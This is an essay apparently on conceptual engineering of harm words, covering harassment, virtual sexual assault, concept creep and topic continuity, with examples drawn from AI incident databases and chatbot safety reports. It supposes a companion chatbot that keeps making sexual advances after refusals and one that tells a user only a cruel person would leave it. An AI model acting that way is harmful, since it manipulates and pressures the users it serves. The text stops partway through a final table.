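There is good evidence that the Cornell group described something that already existed. The professor's conduct had made Wood ill before anyone named it, and the other women recognised her story at once. Haslanger's theory of meaning fits this case. People referred to water long before they knew it was H2O, because they had examples of it and meant "whatever is of the same kind as these". She thinks people can refer to social kinds in this way too. The women had plenty of examples of the conduct, and the phrase referred to the kind those examples belonged to.

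But the group also chose how broad the term would be. "Sexual coercion" would have suited a manager who demands sex in return for promotion, but would have fitted gestures across an office badly. They preferred a wider term because they wanted the same meeting to cover both kinds of conduct. In Williams's case, a court then decided that retaliating against an employee who refuses sexual advances could be sex discrimination under civil rights law, where others had seen a private matter. British legislators later defined harassment partly by its effect on a person's dignity, so discrimination was not the only legal heading available. The wrong therefore existed before it had a name, but people decided what the category would cover and what its legal consequences would be.

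The same uncertainty affects Haslanger's proposals about gender. Pinder (2022), in *Is Haslanger's ameliorative project a successful conceptual engineering project?*, describes two standard readings. The revisionary reading is that Haslanger wants people to change what they mean by "woman", while the revelatory reading is that she is uncovering what the word has meant all along. Her texts support both, and she has called her own discussion of the matter "confused and confusing".

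The difference affects how a database should treat its old entries. An editor who claims to have discovered what harassment always was should correct them, since on that view they were mistaken. The editor can leave them under the old definition, with a date attached, if the category has instead been revised for a new purpose, but then has to defend that purpose.

### A worked example: the concept of AI safety

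In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) apply the ameliorative method to the name of a research field. They think the choice of definition matters because a field's boundaries affect which projects get funded and which experts politicians listen to.

"What Is AI Safety? What Do We Want It to Be?" compares three conceptions of AI safety. Under the Safety Conception, a project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing and deploying AI systems. Many researchers would accept this definition if asked, so it is close to the manifest concept, the one they take themselves to be using. In practice, they often speak as if the field were about catastrophes that future systems might cause, which is the Catastrophic Conception. Others hold the Engineering Conception, which treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that identifies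 hazards in engineered systems and manages the risks.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini then say that the concept should serve two purposes: explaining what unites the field's central research programmes and helping to reduce harm from AI.

| Conception | Does it unite the central research? | Does it help to reduce harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Yes: all of it aims at less harm | Yes: projects compete on how much harm they would prevent |
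| Catastrophic | No: much of the work is on present systems and has no special link to catastrophe | Less: projects on present harms lose out automatically |
| Engineering | No: it leaves out, for instance, arguments about whether AI agents would have reasons to harm people | Less: theorists and governance experts lose out automatically |

They support the first column by observing that language models produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, which is that they were trained on text containing such material. A concept that includes only one of these in the field hides their shared cause. A concept even broader than the Safety Conception would also fail, because it would include projects unrelated to preventing harm. They think questions about whether those who control AI have legitimate power mostly belong outside the field.

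One objection is that a broader field would spend less on preventing catastrophes. They reply that this work would lose only its automatic priority and would still win funding if it prevented more harm than the alternatives, though they suspect it would not. They conclude that the Safety Conception is best on both counts, so AI companies should stop having separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and the two kinds of research should appear at the same conferences.

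The method is admirably open, since a critic can see exactly which purposes led to the verdict, but the argument about harm is weaker than it looks. The Safety Conception only determines which projects belong to the field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine a research community that adopts it and also ranks projects by how much harm each would prevent. Any community that did this reliably would do well. A real one might include everything and then fund whatever is fashionable, in which case a narrower concept could protect important work that few people want to do. Whether the broad concept reduces harm depends partly on how funders and politicians respond to labels, an empirical question on which the paper offers no data.

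The Safety Conception also takes the notion of harm for granted. If people regard a chatbot's advances after a refusal as a defect but not a harm, then research on preventing them isn't AI safety research under this definition. Anyone who adopts it will still need the harm taxonomies, with all their disagreements.

### One word with two extensions

Descriptive and ameliorative definitions of "rape" can classify the same conduct differently. Until 1991, English law generally did not count it as rape when a husband forced his wife to have sex, so a descriptive definition written in 1980 from court decisions would have excluded these cases. An ameliorative definition, which is based on what the category is for, would have included them if its purpose was to protect people's control over who has sexual access to them.

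Cases like this are the strongest reason not to defer to usage. Men had dominated the courts and the legislature, and the official use of the word reflected what they took seriously, even though many wives could have told them it was wrong. A definition that accurately recorded that usage would have passed the neglect on to everyone who relied on it.

A chapter of *Consent and Concepts* (Hodges 2020), written with Ekaterina Botchkina, answers the objection that people who let their values shape a definition are no longer trying to find out the truth. Scientists also decide which concepts to keep. They gave up the aether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, but kept and refined the atom. Hodges and Botchkina propose a "Turning-Out Test", which asks in effect whether things could turn out to be as the revised concept describes them. People could accept that many husbands had turned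 out to be rapists, just as physicists could accept that atoms had turned out to be divisible. How much a definition can change before it is about something else is a further question.

Fair notice is a good argument for descriptive definitions. People should be able to tell in advance what a rule forbids, and they normally rely on the ordinary meaning of its words. The English case tested this argument. In 1991 the House of Lords upheld a husband's conviction for attempted rape, and he complained to the European Court of Human Rights that judges had punished him for something that was lawful when he did it. The court rejected his complaint in 1995, partly because earlier decisions had been narrowing the exemption and he could have foreseen the change. Fair notice therefore allows a rule to depart from existing usage if the change is foreseeable. A company could meet that requirement by publishing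 a new definition of harassment before closing accounts under it.

Public understanding is another reason to stay close to usage. If a database adopts a broad definition of harassment and then reports that AI harassment has doubled, most readers will take the word in its familiar sense and are unlikely to learn the new one. Pinder notes that the public did not start using "woman" as Haslanger defines it, and that nobody has plausibly explained how she could have made that happen. He adds that what counts as success depends on the project. A definition for two hundred trained annotators can succeed without changing how anyone else speaks, if the team explains it wherever the results appear.

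Keeping to ordinary usage also makes it harder for interested parties to define a word to suit themselves. A company that sells companion chatbots could define harassment in its safety report as something only people do, and describe this as a clearer definition. Outsiders could then appeal to the word's ordinary meaning, which the company did not write. Harding and Kirk-Giannini similarly worry that the Catastrophic Conception could let developers talk about safety while resisting effective regulation. But usage offers only partial protection, because powerful people influence it too, as the marital exemption shows. If a revised definition states its purpose explicitly, critics can at least challenge that purpose.

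The importance of these considerations depends on the document. Fair notice matters most in statutes and usage policies, where people can lose their liberty or their account because of a definition they didn't expect. It matters much less in an incident database, which punishes nobody. The greater danger there is that a whole type of complaint goes uncounted. Usage also helps least with new cases. Speakers haven't settled whether a chatbot's persistence counts as harassment, so a definition that only records usage must leave that case open.

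A database editor can get some of the benefits of both approaches by using two fields, one for the complainant's own word for what happened and one for the category under the database's published definition. If many people write "harassment" but their complaints repeatedly fall under other categories, the editor has reason to review the definition.

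## When should an old harm word be extended to a new case?

In a virtual-reality game, one player makes their avatar grope another player's avatar. An editor recording the complaint can extend the term "sexual assault" to cover this or look for another term. Unlike the case of the chatbot that ignores "stop", this one has a human wrongdoer, a human victim and an event that really took place. It lacks only bodily contact between the two people, which makes it easier to see what the choice of term depends on.

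### Exporting a concept to a virtual world

The philosophers Montefiore and Podosky ask more generally whether people should take a concept that developed offline and apply it to a virtual world. They suggest asking this because two more familiar questions have proved hard to answer.

One question is whether a virtual act is morally wrong. Running over a pedestrian in the video game *Grand Theft Auto IV* seems harmless because nobody really dies. But the same defence would excuse a game in which the player commits sexual assault, which most people find repugnant. Philosophers call this mismatch the Gamer's Dilemma and have not agreed on a solution.

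The other question is whether the virtual act is an instance of the real one. Philip Brey distinguishes things that a computer can reproduce from things it can only simulate. A lie on a video call is a real lie, and online chess is real chess. A tennis video game only simulates tennis, and Roger Federer's skill on court would be little help in playing it. By this test, most virtual sexual assaults are only simulations, but the test doesn't explain why people object to them.

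Montefiore and Podosky draw instead on Queloz's account, in which the point of a concept is what having it does for the people who use it, given their needs. In Edward Craig's account of knowledge, for example, people who depend on one another for information need to know whom to ask, and the point of the concept of knowledge is to help them identify good informants.

Montefiore and Podosky would decide whether to extend "murder" to video games by first working out what people need the word for, and then checking whether players have the same need. Someone who calls a killing murder is demanding justice, which usually leads to an investigation and a trial. Nobody needs a trial over a computer-controlled pedestrian in a single-player game, so the concept would serve no purpose there.

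Sometimes a concept would be useful in the new setting, but for a different reason than before. Suppose players started to say "murder" when someone destroyed a character that had taken months to build, because they wanted a reason to ban the culprit from the server. A point-focused person would object because the word would no longer serve its original purpose. A need-focused person would accept the new use because it meets a real need among the players. Montefiore and Podosky also allow for intermediate views, in which people weigh both considerations against others, such as justice and how practical it would be to introduce a new word.

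They lean towards not exporting a concept whose point would change. They mainly worry about what they call exportation feedback, in which a word picks up new associations in the virtual world that then affect how people understand it in the real one. If people get used to calling events in realistic video games "murder", real murder might come to seem less tragic. They have the same worry about "sexual assault", because feminists worked for decades to make people take it seriously. As a precaution, they recommend exporting a concept only with very good reason to believe that it won't cause harmful feedback. It is easier to reconsider a decision to wait than to withdraw a word that has caught on.

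### What the method leaves undecided

Montefiore and Podosky discuss the objection that their question gives no more guidance than the old ones, since nobody has shown whether to focus on points or needs. They reply that once someone has chosen a focus, the rest depends on facts about what people need and what the concept does, and that these facts can in principle be discovered. This is true, but people who disagree about whether to call something assault may also disagree about which focus to choose.

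Another objection is that people can't decide whether to call a virtual killing murder until they know whether it is murder, or at least whether it is wrong in a similar way. Montefiore and Podosky answer that people don't have to settle those questions first and can weigh moral and metaphysical considerations along with everything else.

That reply works better for metaphysics than for ethics. An editor can choose a label without deciding whether an avatar is part of a person, but will find it hard to say what a player needs after her avatar is groped without judging whether anyone wronged her. A mute button may be enough if nobody did, but otherwise she needs the platform or the police to act against whoever wronged her.

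The precautionary rule also accounts for the harm that exporting a word might do but not for the harm of waiting. A player whose complaint fits no category gets no help in the meantime. The weight the rule deserves therefore depends on how likely feedback is, which is partly an empirical question.

### Sexual assault of an avatar

Reports of virtual sexual assault are older than modern headsets. Danaher (2018), in *The Law and Ethics of Virtual Sexual Assault*, recounts the best-known early case, which took place in 1993 in LambdaMOO, a text-only virtual world. A character called Mr. Bungle used a "voodoo doll" program to take control of two other users' characters and force them into sexual acts.

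*From Virtual Rape to Meta-rape* (McGlynn and Rigotti, 2025) describes several later cases. In 2007 Belgian police investigated a similar incident in the virtual world Second Life but brought no charges. In 2016 Jordan Belamire was playing the virtual-reality game QuiVr when another player, who could tell only from her voice that she was a woman, rubbed her avatar's chest, chased her and reached for her crotch. She told him to stop. In 2021 a group of male avatars sexually harassed Nina Patel in Meta's Horizon Worlds and took photographs. Patel froze and could not turn on the safety barriers.

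In 2024 newspapers reported that British police were investigating an attack by several strangers on a teenage girl's avatar. Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, said it was the first such case British police had investigated and that they would not reveal more details. Some commentators dismissed the crime as imaginary and said the girl could have taken off her headset.

McGlynn and Rigotti reply that users tend to identify with their avatars, and that companies design these worlds to feel real. A woman who takes off her headset also leaves the virtual space to her harassers. Belamire is only one person, but she had been groped both in virtual reality and in real life, and she said the psychological trauma was "about the same".

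Danaher's *The Ethics of Virtual Sexual Assault* argues that the potential harm and lack of consent make a good initial case for treating such acts as serious wrongs. Danaher considers the objections that the acts aren't real, that they are just part of a game, and that users have given unrestricted consent. The last two have some force in a game whose rules include the conduct. But QuiVr is an archery game, and someone who agrees to be shot at with virtual arrows hasn't agreed to be groped, just as a boxer who agrees to be punched hasn't agreed to be bitten.

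Even if the groping is seriously wrong, it may not be sexual assault. A point-focused editor would ask what that category is for. If its point is to protect people's bodies from unwanted sexual contact, the concept loses its point in virtual reality. If its point is to protect people's control over who involves them in sexual activity, the concept keeps its point in nearly every case, including LambdaMOO. McGlynn and Rigotti favour something like the broader description, since they think the basic wrong is the violation of sexual autonomy and integrity. Montefiore and Podosky give no rule for choosing how broadly to describe a concept's point, and whether the groping counts as sexual assault depends on that choice.

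English law defines sexual assault as intentional sexual touching without consent, and touching includes touching "with anything else" and "through anything". The courts have applied this to touching through clothes. McGlynn and Rigotti argue that it could also cover touching through an avatar when the victim feels a physical sensation, for example from a haptic glove or bodysuit.

They doubt that police and courts will agree. The offence of exposure did not explicitly require anyone to be physically present, but the authorities consistently refused to apply it to people who sent unsolicited genital images, so Parliament had to create a separate offence of cyberflashing. The argument itself also has a problem, because it would make the same groping an assault if the victim wore a haptic vest but not if she wore only a headset. Yet sexual assault offline doesn't depend on the victim feeling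 anything, since sexually touching an unconscious person also counts, but it does involve physical contact with the victim's body, which virtual cases lack.

An editor who focuses on needs would reach different answers for different users of the category. After an assault on an avatar, the victim needs other people to recognise what happened and act on it, and the platform's moderators need a rule that lets them remove the culprit. The term "sexual assault" could meet both needs. But a police force also uses the category to plan medical examinations and the collection of forensic evidence from victims' bodies, which an assault on an avatar doesn't require. Its statistics would be less useful for planning if they combined physical assaults with assaults on avatars.

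### Qualifying the old word or coining a new one

The simplest alternative is to use an existing word that already fits. The Prindle Institute's *Sexual Violence in the Metaverse* notes that sexual harassment requires no physical presence, but that these acts are much harder to describe as physical violence. An editor could record the groping as harassment and leave the definition of assault alone. The disadvantage is that harassment also covers lewd remarks, so the label would not show that Belamire complained about more than that.

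Another solution is to qualify the old word, as in "virtual sexual assault". McGlynn and Rigotti object that "virtual" suggests the event didn't really happen. They compare it to "fake" in "deepfake", which encourages people to dismiss the harm even though one victim said the videos "feel real".

The objection to "virtual" is right, but it doesn't apply to every qualifier. An adjective can say where or how something happened, as in "online fraud", or imply that it wasn't quite the real thing, as in "virtual certainty". "Virtual assault" could mean either. "Sexual assault through an avatar" is longer, but it doesn't suggest that the assault was imaginary.

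McGlynn and Rigotti propose a new term instead, "meta-rape". It covers all non-consensual, intrusive sexual conduct in the metaverse that someone commits or experiences through an avatar. They divide it into five categories:

- sexual assault, where avatars make contact and users may feel it through haptic devices
- sexual harassment without contact, such as threats, gestures and rape "jokes"
- image-based abuse, such as recording an assault and sharing it
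- conduct specific to the metaverse, such as hijacking someone's avatar or staying close to a user who has blocked the offender, which they call "shadow presence"
- forms that nobody has imagined yet, a category they deliberately leave empty.

McGlynn and Rigotti intend "meta-rape" as an umbrella concept, not the name of a criminal offence. They use "meta" because it refers to the metaverse without implying unreality, and because the unfamiliar word may make people think again. They use "rape" for its seriousness, following the phrase "rape culture", which activists have long applied to more than rape. Some victims already use the word, including Patel, who described a "virtual gang rape".

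They acknowledge that a separate term may suggest these acts are less serious than their offline counterparts. They also acknowledge that "rape" may obscure how varied the acts are, and that some victims may not recognise their own experience in that word. They rejected "meta-assault" because it doesn't convey that the conduct is sexual or that the victims are mostly women.

There is a stronger case for having an umbrella term than for using "meta-rape" as that term. A shared term helps people see what a hijacked avatar and a persistent follower have in common, much as the Cornell group wanted one name for both subtle and blatant behaviour. But "meta-rape" is only partly new, because it applies the existing word "rape" to conduct that few people would call rape offline. For example, a rape joke told in an office is harassment, but the same joke told in the metaverse would be a form of meta-rape.

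McGlynn and Rigotti don't see this as a drawback, because they reject the usual ranking of sexual offences by physical severity. They point out that supposedly minor offences can devastate their victims. Still, a moderator choosing between a warning and a permanent ban needs some ranking, and a term that covers both a joke and an assault doesn't provide one.

For criminal law, they prefer a general offence of intimate intrusion that doesn't depend on any particular technology. Their model is the Swedish offence of sexual molestation, which includes words or acts likely to violate a person's sexual integrity. Courts have applied it to cyberflashing and upskirting (secretly photographing under someone's clothes). Because this kind of definition specifies the interest it protects, lawmakers don't need to revise it for each new device. But it gives people less notice of exactly what is forbidden.

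### Does a word lose force as it spreads?

Exportation feedback is a special case of the worry that harm words lose meaning as people apply them more widely. In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" for the gradual spread of harm concepts, and gave abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice as examples. In his terms, a concept creeps horizontally when people apply it to new kinds of case, and vertically when they apply it to milder ones.

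The meaning of "bullying" has expanded both horizontally, to new kinds of cases, and vertically, to less severe ones. In the 1970s, researchers used the word for children intentionally and repeatedly mistreating a weaker child. People now also apply it to adults at work and to messages online, which is horizontal creep, and often drop the requirement of repetition, which is vertical creep. Extending "sexual assault" to avatars would be mainly horizontal, whereas applying a word that contains "rape" to jokes and staring is vertical as well.

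In *Harm Inflation*, McGrath and Haslam used three studies to develop a questionnaire with sixty-six short scenarios that measures how broadly a person understands bullying, prejudice, trauma and mental disorder. Any single account of the current concept of bullying therefore averages over people who draw the line in different places. Not every concept drifts towards milder cases, either. In 2023, Haslam and colleagues published a study of decades of texts that mention anxiety and depression, which found that the surrounding words had become more severe.

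Haslam's group also ran experiments to test whether broader concepts lose force (Dakin et al., 2023). Participants read either marginal or typical examples of workplace bullying, trauma or sexual harassment, and those who read the marginal ones considered that kind of harm less serious. This is fairly direct evidence of dilution, but it shows only what people thought shortly after reading, and the marginal examples were milder as well as less typical. It therefore counts more against "meta-rape", which covers a wide range of severity, than against extending "sexual assault" to an experience that the victim found about as traumatic as the offline kind.

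Broadening a harm word can also correct earlier neglect. The psychologist Mina Cikara replied to Haslam that broader concepts can empower people whose injuries others used to ignore. English judges widened "rape" when they ended the marital exemption, and few people now regard that as a loss of precision. Haslam's theory describes how concepts spread, and it doesn't imply that their original scope was right.

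### When clear cases become rare

People may also widen a category without meaning to. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the range. For some students, that share then fell in steps and was 6% from the 351st dot on. These students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students for whom the share stayed at 50% showed no such change.

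The first study had only twenty-one usable participants, but the effect persisted through several variations. It appeared when the experimenters warned students that blue dots would become less common, and when the decrease was sudden. In a version with ninety-one students, the experimenters told some participants to judge consistently and offered some of these a chance at a $10 bonus for doing so. The instruction alone did not help, but adding the bonus made the estimated effect about 30% smaller. When blue dots became more common instead, students narrowed what they counted as blue.

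Levari and colleagues then asked forty-eight students to judge whether computer-generated faces were threatening. As threatening faces became rare, the students started to see a threat in more of the neutral ones. Finally, eighty-four students acted as an ethics board and decided whether to approve 240 research proposals, which other people had already rated for how ethical they were. One ambiguous proposal was to give participants a plant that would cause itching while telling them it was a remedy for itching. When the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

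The experiments suggest that a company could make its chatbot much safer but underestimate the improvement because its annotators had started to flag milder messages. But the experiments measured which cases people put in a category, not how seriously people take those cases, so they don't test dilution. Each experiment also used a single scale, from purple to blue or from ethical to unethical, whereas an assault on an avatar differs in kind from other assaults. Levari and colleagues take no position on whether the broadening of social concepts is good or bad.

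The effect also depends on the task. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that when people search for a target among other things, rare targets usually make them more conservative, so they miss more of them. They found that feedback helps to explain the difference, because people tend to widen the category when nobody tells them whether their answers are right. A team that wants a stable harassment category could therefore give annotators regular feedback, though this works only for cases whose labels the team has already agreed on.

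When annotators start flagging more kinds of message as harassment, they may have recognised a neglected harm, or their standard may have drifted because serious cases became rare. An editor can't tell which from the increase alone. One check is to mix in older messages and see whether the annotators now judge those differently too. If they do, their standard has changed, and the editor can decide whether the new one is better instead of adopting it by accident.

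### Choosing between the options

A new category is worth adding when people cannot express an important harm without it. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) applies such a test to HARM66+, its list of sixty-six harms in eleven categories. Khan and Prithula imagine removing each category in turn, and they keep it if nobody could then express some class of morally important harms without losing part of their moral meaning.

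All eleven categories passed the test. That result would be more informative if independent judges had applied the test, or if some category had failed. The test also detects only unnecessary categories, not missing ones. HARM66+ has entries for mental health harm and for loss of individual control, but none specifically for sexual violence. An editor could file Belamire's complaint under those two headings, but a reader would not learn from them that someone had groped her. The test is therefore more helpful in reverse, when an editor describes a new complaint using only the existing categories and checks what is lost.

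A concept may still work but lack a good name. For such cases, *Linguistic innovation for gender terms* (2023) proposes keeping the concept unchanged and replacing the word. Its example is using "she" as a noun in place of "woman", with a social norm against the older word because of its associations with subordination. It argues that people can choose their words much more easily than their concepts. Someone who recognises drakes by their plumage doesn't consult the definition "male duck", and a new definition would hardly change what they call a drake. Experienced annotators may likewise keep recognising "assault" by its familiar features after a team rewrites the instructions.

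Renaming also has drawbacks, because a replacement that everyone understands may carry over the old associations, and an unfamiliar one takes time to learn. Campaigners who replaced "revenge porn" with "image-based abuse" accepted a less familiar name to get rid of a misleading one.

The table compares the five main options.

| Option | Example | What favours it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the old word | Record the groping of an avatar as "sexual assault" | The new case shares what made the old cases wrong, and people need a similar response | People take the word less seriously, or statistics become harder to interpret |
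| Split the category | Divide "sexual assault" into assaults on the body and assaults through an avatar | Both are serious, but people need to respond to them differently | People treat assaults through an avatar as second-class |
| Rename it | Keep the cases now called "virtual rape" but drop "virtual" | The grouping is useful and the word misleads | The new word inherits the old associations, or few people understand it |
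| Coin a word | "Shadow presence" for an offender who stays nearby after the user has blocked him | Existing words leave out something important | Victims don't know the word and cannot search for it |
| Leave the words alone | File the groping under "sexual harassment" | An existing category fits well enough, or too little is known to choose | A distinct kind of harm goes uncounted |

Splitting the category is probably the best way for an incident database to record assaults on avatars. Researchers can count the two kinds of assault separately or together, and if the distinction turns out not to matter, the editor can merge the headings without rereading every complaint. That also addresses much of the worry about irreversible changes behind the precautionary rule. A court has less freedom, since it must decide whether the defendant committed the offence as the statute defines it. If judges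 won't read "touching" to include avatars, the legislature will have to choose between widening the definition and creating a new offence.

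## If the definition changes, is it still the same harm?

Suppose a company that runs a companion chatbot publishes a yearly safety report. In the first year, it defines harassment as the chatbot making a sexual advance after the user has refused one, and it reports 1,000 cases. In the second year, it changes the definition to require at least three refusals, and it reports 400. The chatbot and its users behaved exactly as before, but the company announces that harassment has fallen by 60%.

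Most readers who learned of the new definition would feel cheated. It is harder to say what the company did wrong, since people often revise definitions for good reasons. Philosophers discuss this as a problem of topic continuity, which is whether a revised definition is still about the same subject as the old one.

### Strawson's objection to Carnap

In 1963 P. F. Strawson objected to Carnap's method of explication, which replaces an everyday concept with a more exact one. Someone puzzled by an everyday concept wants to understand that concept. Strawson compared offering a scientific substitute to giving a physiology textbook to a man who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart. In the collection Burgess and colleagues edited, Amie Thomasson quotes his complaint that this is not "to solve the typical philosophical problem, but to change the subject".

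Strawson was writing about philosophical puzzles, but Herman Cappelen has turned his complaint into a general challenge. If a revision changes which cases a word applies to, perhaps it always changes the topic, so nobody can improve a concept, only replace it. The company's users wanted to know how often the chatbot carries on after a refusal, but the company answered a question about three refusals.

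The general challenge also applies to revisions that seem reasonable. Suppose the company had instead started to count users who wrote "I'm uncomfortable" but didn't write "no". That would also have changed the extension of "harassment", yet few people would accuse the company of changing the subject. A good reply to Strawson should explain how the two revisions differ.

### Staying on topic with a different extension

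Cappelen begins with how people report what others have said. One teacher calls Jill smart compared with her class, and another calls her smart compared with the whole school. Their standards differ a little, but we can correctly report that both said Jill is smart. Cappelen concludes that people can say the same thing with words whose meanings differ slightly, and he applies this to revised definitions. "Family" now covers more households than it once did, but speakers before and after the change were all talking about families.

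In 2006, for example, the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto. The number of recognized planets in the solar system fell from nine to eight, but astronomers kept talking about planets, and nobody thought one had disappeared.

By this standard the company is still talking about harassment, which seems right. But people can talk about the same topic without their figures being comparable. If a nursery teacher calls Jill tall and a basketball coach later says she isn't, both are talking about her height, but she hasn't become shorter. The shared topic even helps make the company's announcement misleading, because it leads readers to treat the second figure as a continuation of the first.

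Cappelen takes sameness of topic as basic and doesn't try to define it, so his reply gives little help in deciding when a revision has gone too far. The company could require three refusals this year, five next year and ten the year after, and claim each time that it had made only a small change.

### Keeping the same function

Other philosophers look for continuity in what a concept does. In her chapter of the same collection, Haslanger distinguishes a concept's role in people's lives from its content, which is roughly the range of possible cases it covers. For generations, Americans mostly used "family" for a husband, his wife and her biological children. Haslanger suggests the concept's role was to help people organise domestic life, including raising children and sharing money. If that role is essential to the concept and the content isn't, people who began to count adoptive and same-sex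 families improved the concept they already had. She doesn't claim every concept works this way.

Thomasson gives a similar account of marriage. If one function of the concept is to mark close relationships that deserve special legal and social status, including same-sex couples serves that function better than excluding them.

Cappelen doubts that concepts have functions, apart from trivial ones. The function of "salmon" is to let people talk about salmon, which they do for all sorts of purposes. On this view, any definition of "harassment" would preserve the word's function, since it would let people talk about harassment.

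Thomasson replies that people use forks and screwdrivers for all sorts of purposes too, yet these tools still have functions. She draws on two accounts from the philosophy of biology. For Ruth Millikan, a thing's function is what its predecessors did that explains why copies of it still exist. Hearts still exist because earlier hearts pumped blood, so their function is to pump blood. For Robert Cummins, a thing's function is what it now contributes to a larger system. Neither account makes function depend on what anyone intends. Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp also put function at the centre of their 2020 theory of conceptual engineering and favour a historical account like Millikan's.

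This reply does distinguish between the company's two possible revisions. Companies and regulators presumably count harassment to learn how often users cannot stop unwanted advances, and so whether somebody needs to act. Counting users who write "I'm uncomfortable" makes the figure more useful for that purpose, while ignoring the first two refusals makes it less useful. The company can't avoid this conclusion by declaring that it only ever meant the figure as a guide for its engineers, because its present intentions don't determine why people have kept the category.

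But a category can have more than one function, and the narrower count may help engineers find the worst faults. Two categories can also serve the same function without being about the same thing. For example, the company could count users who delete the app in the middle of a sexual conversation. That figure might track unwanted advances quite well, but it would still be a count of people leaving the app.

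Thomasson doesn't think there is a single correct test of sameness. In her view, people can define "same topic" to suit their purposes. Someone writing the history of a word will trace how it developed, while someone else may care about which things it applies to or what function it serves. This explains most of what is wrong with the announcement. Whether the company is still reporting on harassment depends largely on whether the category serves the same function as before. But the two figures can't show that harassment has fallen, because they count different kinds of case.

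### What the word meant all along

Derek Ball, in another chapter, denies that a revised definition normally changes a word's meaning. He points to the debate over same-sex marriage, in which opponents often said the purpose of marriage is to produce children. If the two sides had meant different things by "marriage", supporters could have replied that this might be true of the opponents' kind of marriage but had nothing to do with theirs. Instead they felt they had to refute it, for instance by pointing out that elderly couples marry. Ball thinks this makes sense only if both sides were arguing about the same thing.

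People who changed their minds also tend to say that they used to be wrong about marriage, not that the word used to mean something else. Ball accepts this. On his view, when people come to accept a definition on reasonable grounds, their acceptance helps determine what the word meant all along. He thinks the alternative is worse than the odd result that a later debate could affect what an earlier speaker meant, because the alternative implies that people who changed their minds for good reasons were making a mistake.

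He accepts that people sometimes do change the subject. If someone declares that "leg" now covers tails, "horses have five legs" becomes true in the new sense, but anyone who said that horses have four legs was not mistaken.

On Ball's view, the company cannot defend its headline. If it only announced the new definition, it changed the subject, as with the tails. If it persuaded people with good arguments that one or two refusals were never enough for harassment, then its first report was wrong. It should recount the first year's cases, and it will find 400, so the number of cases has not fallen.

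The view is less useful while people are still arguing. Ball admits that it makes no definite prediction about disputes that never end, and disputes about harm words often never end. A moderator who has to apply a rule now can't wait for the dispute to be settled. The view also depends heavily on what counts as reasonable grounds, since a large company might get its definition accepted mainly by repeating it.

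### Concepts and conceptions

Ball can hold that meaning stays the same because he thinks people can share a concept while disagreeing about much of what falls under it. Philosophers often describe such people as sharing a concept but having different conceptions of it, or working ideas of how to apply it. Ronald Dworkin, in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), imagined a father who tells his children not to treat others unfairly. The father has some examples in mind, but he wants his children to be fair, not just to follow his view of fairness, which he may later find was mistaken.

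New technology makes the distinction hard to apply. Haslanger borrows the example of William III of England, who thought about war with France but could not have imagined nuclear war. People now distinguish kinds of war that he could not, but in an important sense they still share his broad concept of war.

Guido Löhr, who wrote with Hopster on conceptual disruption, asks the same question about technologies that disrupt society. Did the ventilator change the concept of death, or did doctors keep the concept and apply it differently? The question is hard to answer without a theory of where one concept ends and another begins. Löhr suggests that philosophers can avoid the problem by studying networks of related concepts, especially the inferences people draw from one to another. *Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies* also allows that a disruption may affect a single concept or a whole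 conceptual scheme.

The ventilator, for example, made a beating heart less reliable as a sign that a patient was alive, and this was enough to cause trouble in hospitals whether or not the concept of death had changed.

An editor can examine "harassment" in the same way. When people hear that Ana was harassed, they normally infer that she didn't welcome the conduct and that somebody did it and is to blame. If a chatbot makes the advances, they can still infer that she didn't welcome them, but probably not that the conversation included a harasser who is to blame. The editor can explain this in a note beside the category without deciding whether the concept has changed.

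The approach also reveals the problem with the safety report. A reader who sees "400 cases of harassment" will infer that the chatbot persisted after a refusal only 400 times, which is false under the new definition. The company should warn readers of this next to the figure. But listing inferences will not always be enough, because a judge deciding whether the defendant's conduct was harassment under the statute must choose which of the usual inferences are essential.

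### When people disagree about how to use a word

Two reviewers at the company read a chat log. Every night for a month, when the user wanted to go to bed, the chatbot wrote that only a cruel person would leave it by itself. One reviewer calls this emotional abuse and the other disagrees, though they agree about what the chatbot wrote and how the user felt.

On the account in Plunkett and Sundell's *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (2013), the reviewers may be engaged in a metalinguistic negotiation. In such a dispute, people use a word in competing ways and thereby argue, usually without saying so, about how to use it. *Varieties of metalinguistic negotiation* lists the standard examples, such as whether a horse can be an athlete and whether waterboarding is torture.

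Plunkett and Sundell developed the idea in response to a story by R. M. Hare. A missionary and a group of cannibals both use "good" to praise people, but the missionary applies it to the meek and the cannibals to those who collect many scalps. (Plunkett and Sundell distance themselves from the story's stereotypes.) Hare thought that since the missionary and the cannibals obviously disagree, they must mean the same thing by "good". Plunkett and Sundell argue instead that two people can mean different things by a word and still disagree about which meaning they ought to use.

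This weakens Strawson's objection in one respect. Even if the company has changed the subject, a critic who insists that advances after one refusal are harassment may be objecting to that change. The two would then have a real disagreement with practical consequences.

A dictionary wouldn't settle such disputes. In Cappelen's thought experiment, an all-knowing god tells everyone that "torture", as English speakers use it, doesn't cover waterboarding. People would almost certainly keep arguing about whether waterboarding is torture, so they probably weren't arguing only about what the word currently means.

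Critics think Plunkett and Sundell see these negotiations in too many places. *Spicy, tall, and metalinguistic negotiations* (2023) objects that their account implies that speakers are oblivious to what they are saying, since people who argue about torture believe they are discussing torture and not vocabulary. Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, argues that these negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. That might be so, since the reviewers could agree to reserve "abuse" for human conduct and still disagree about whether the company had done something seriously wrong.

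The reviewers can find out what kind of dispute they are having by no longer using the word "abuse" and seeing what they still disagree about. David Chalmers suggested this method in "Verbal Disputes" (2011).

| What still divides the reviewers | Kind of dispute | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the user had asked for a melodramatic character | Factual | The full log, or the user's own account |
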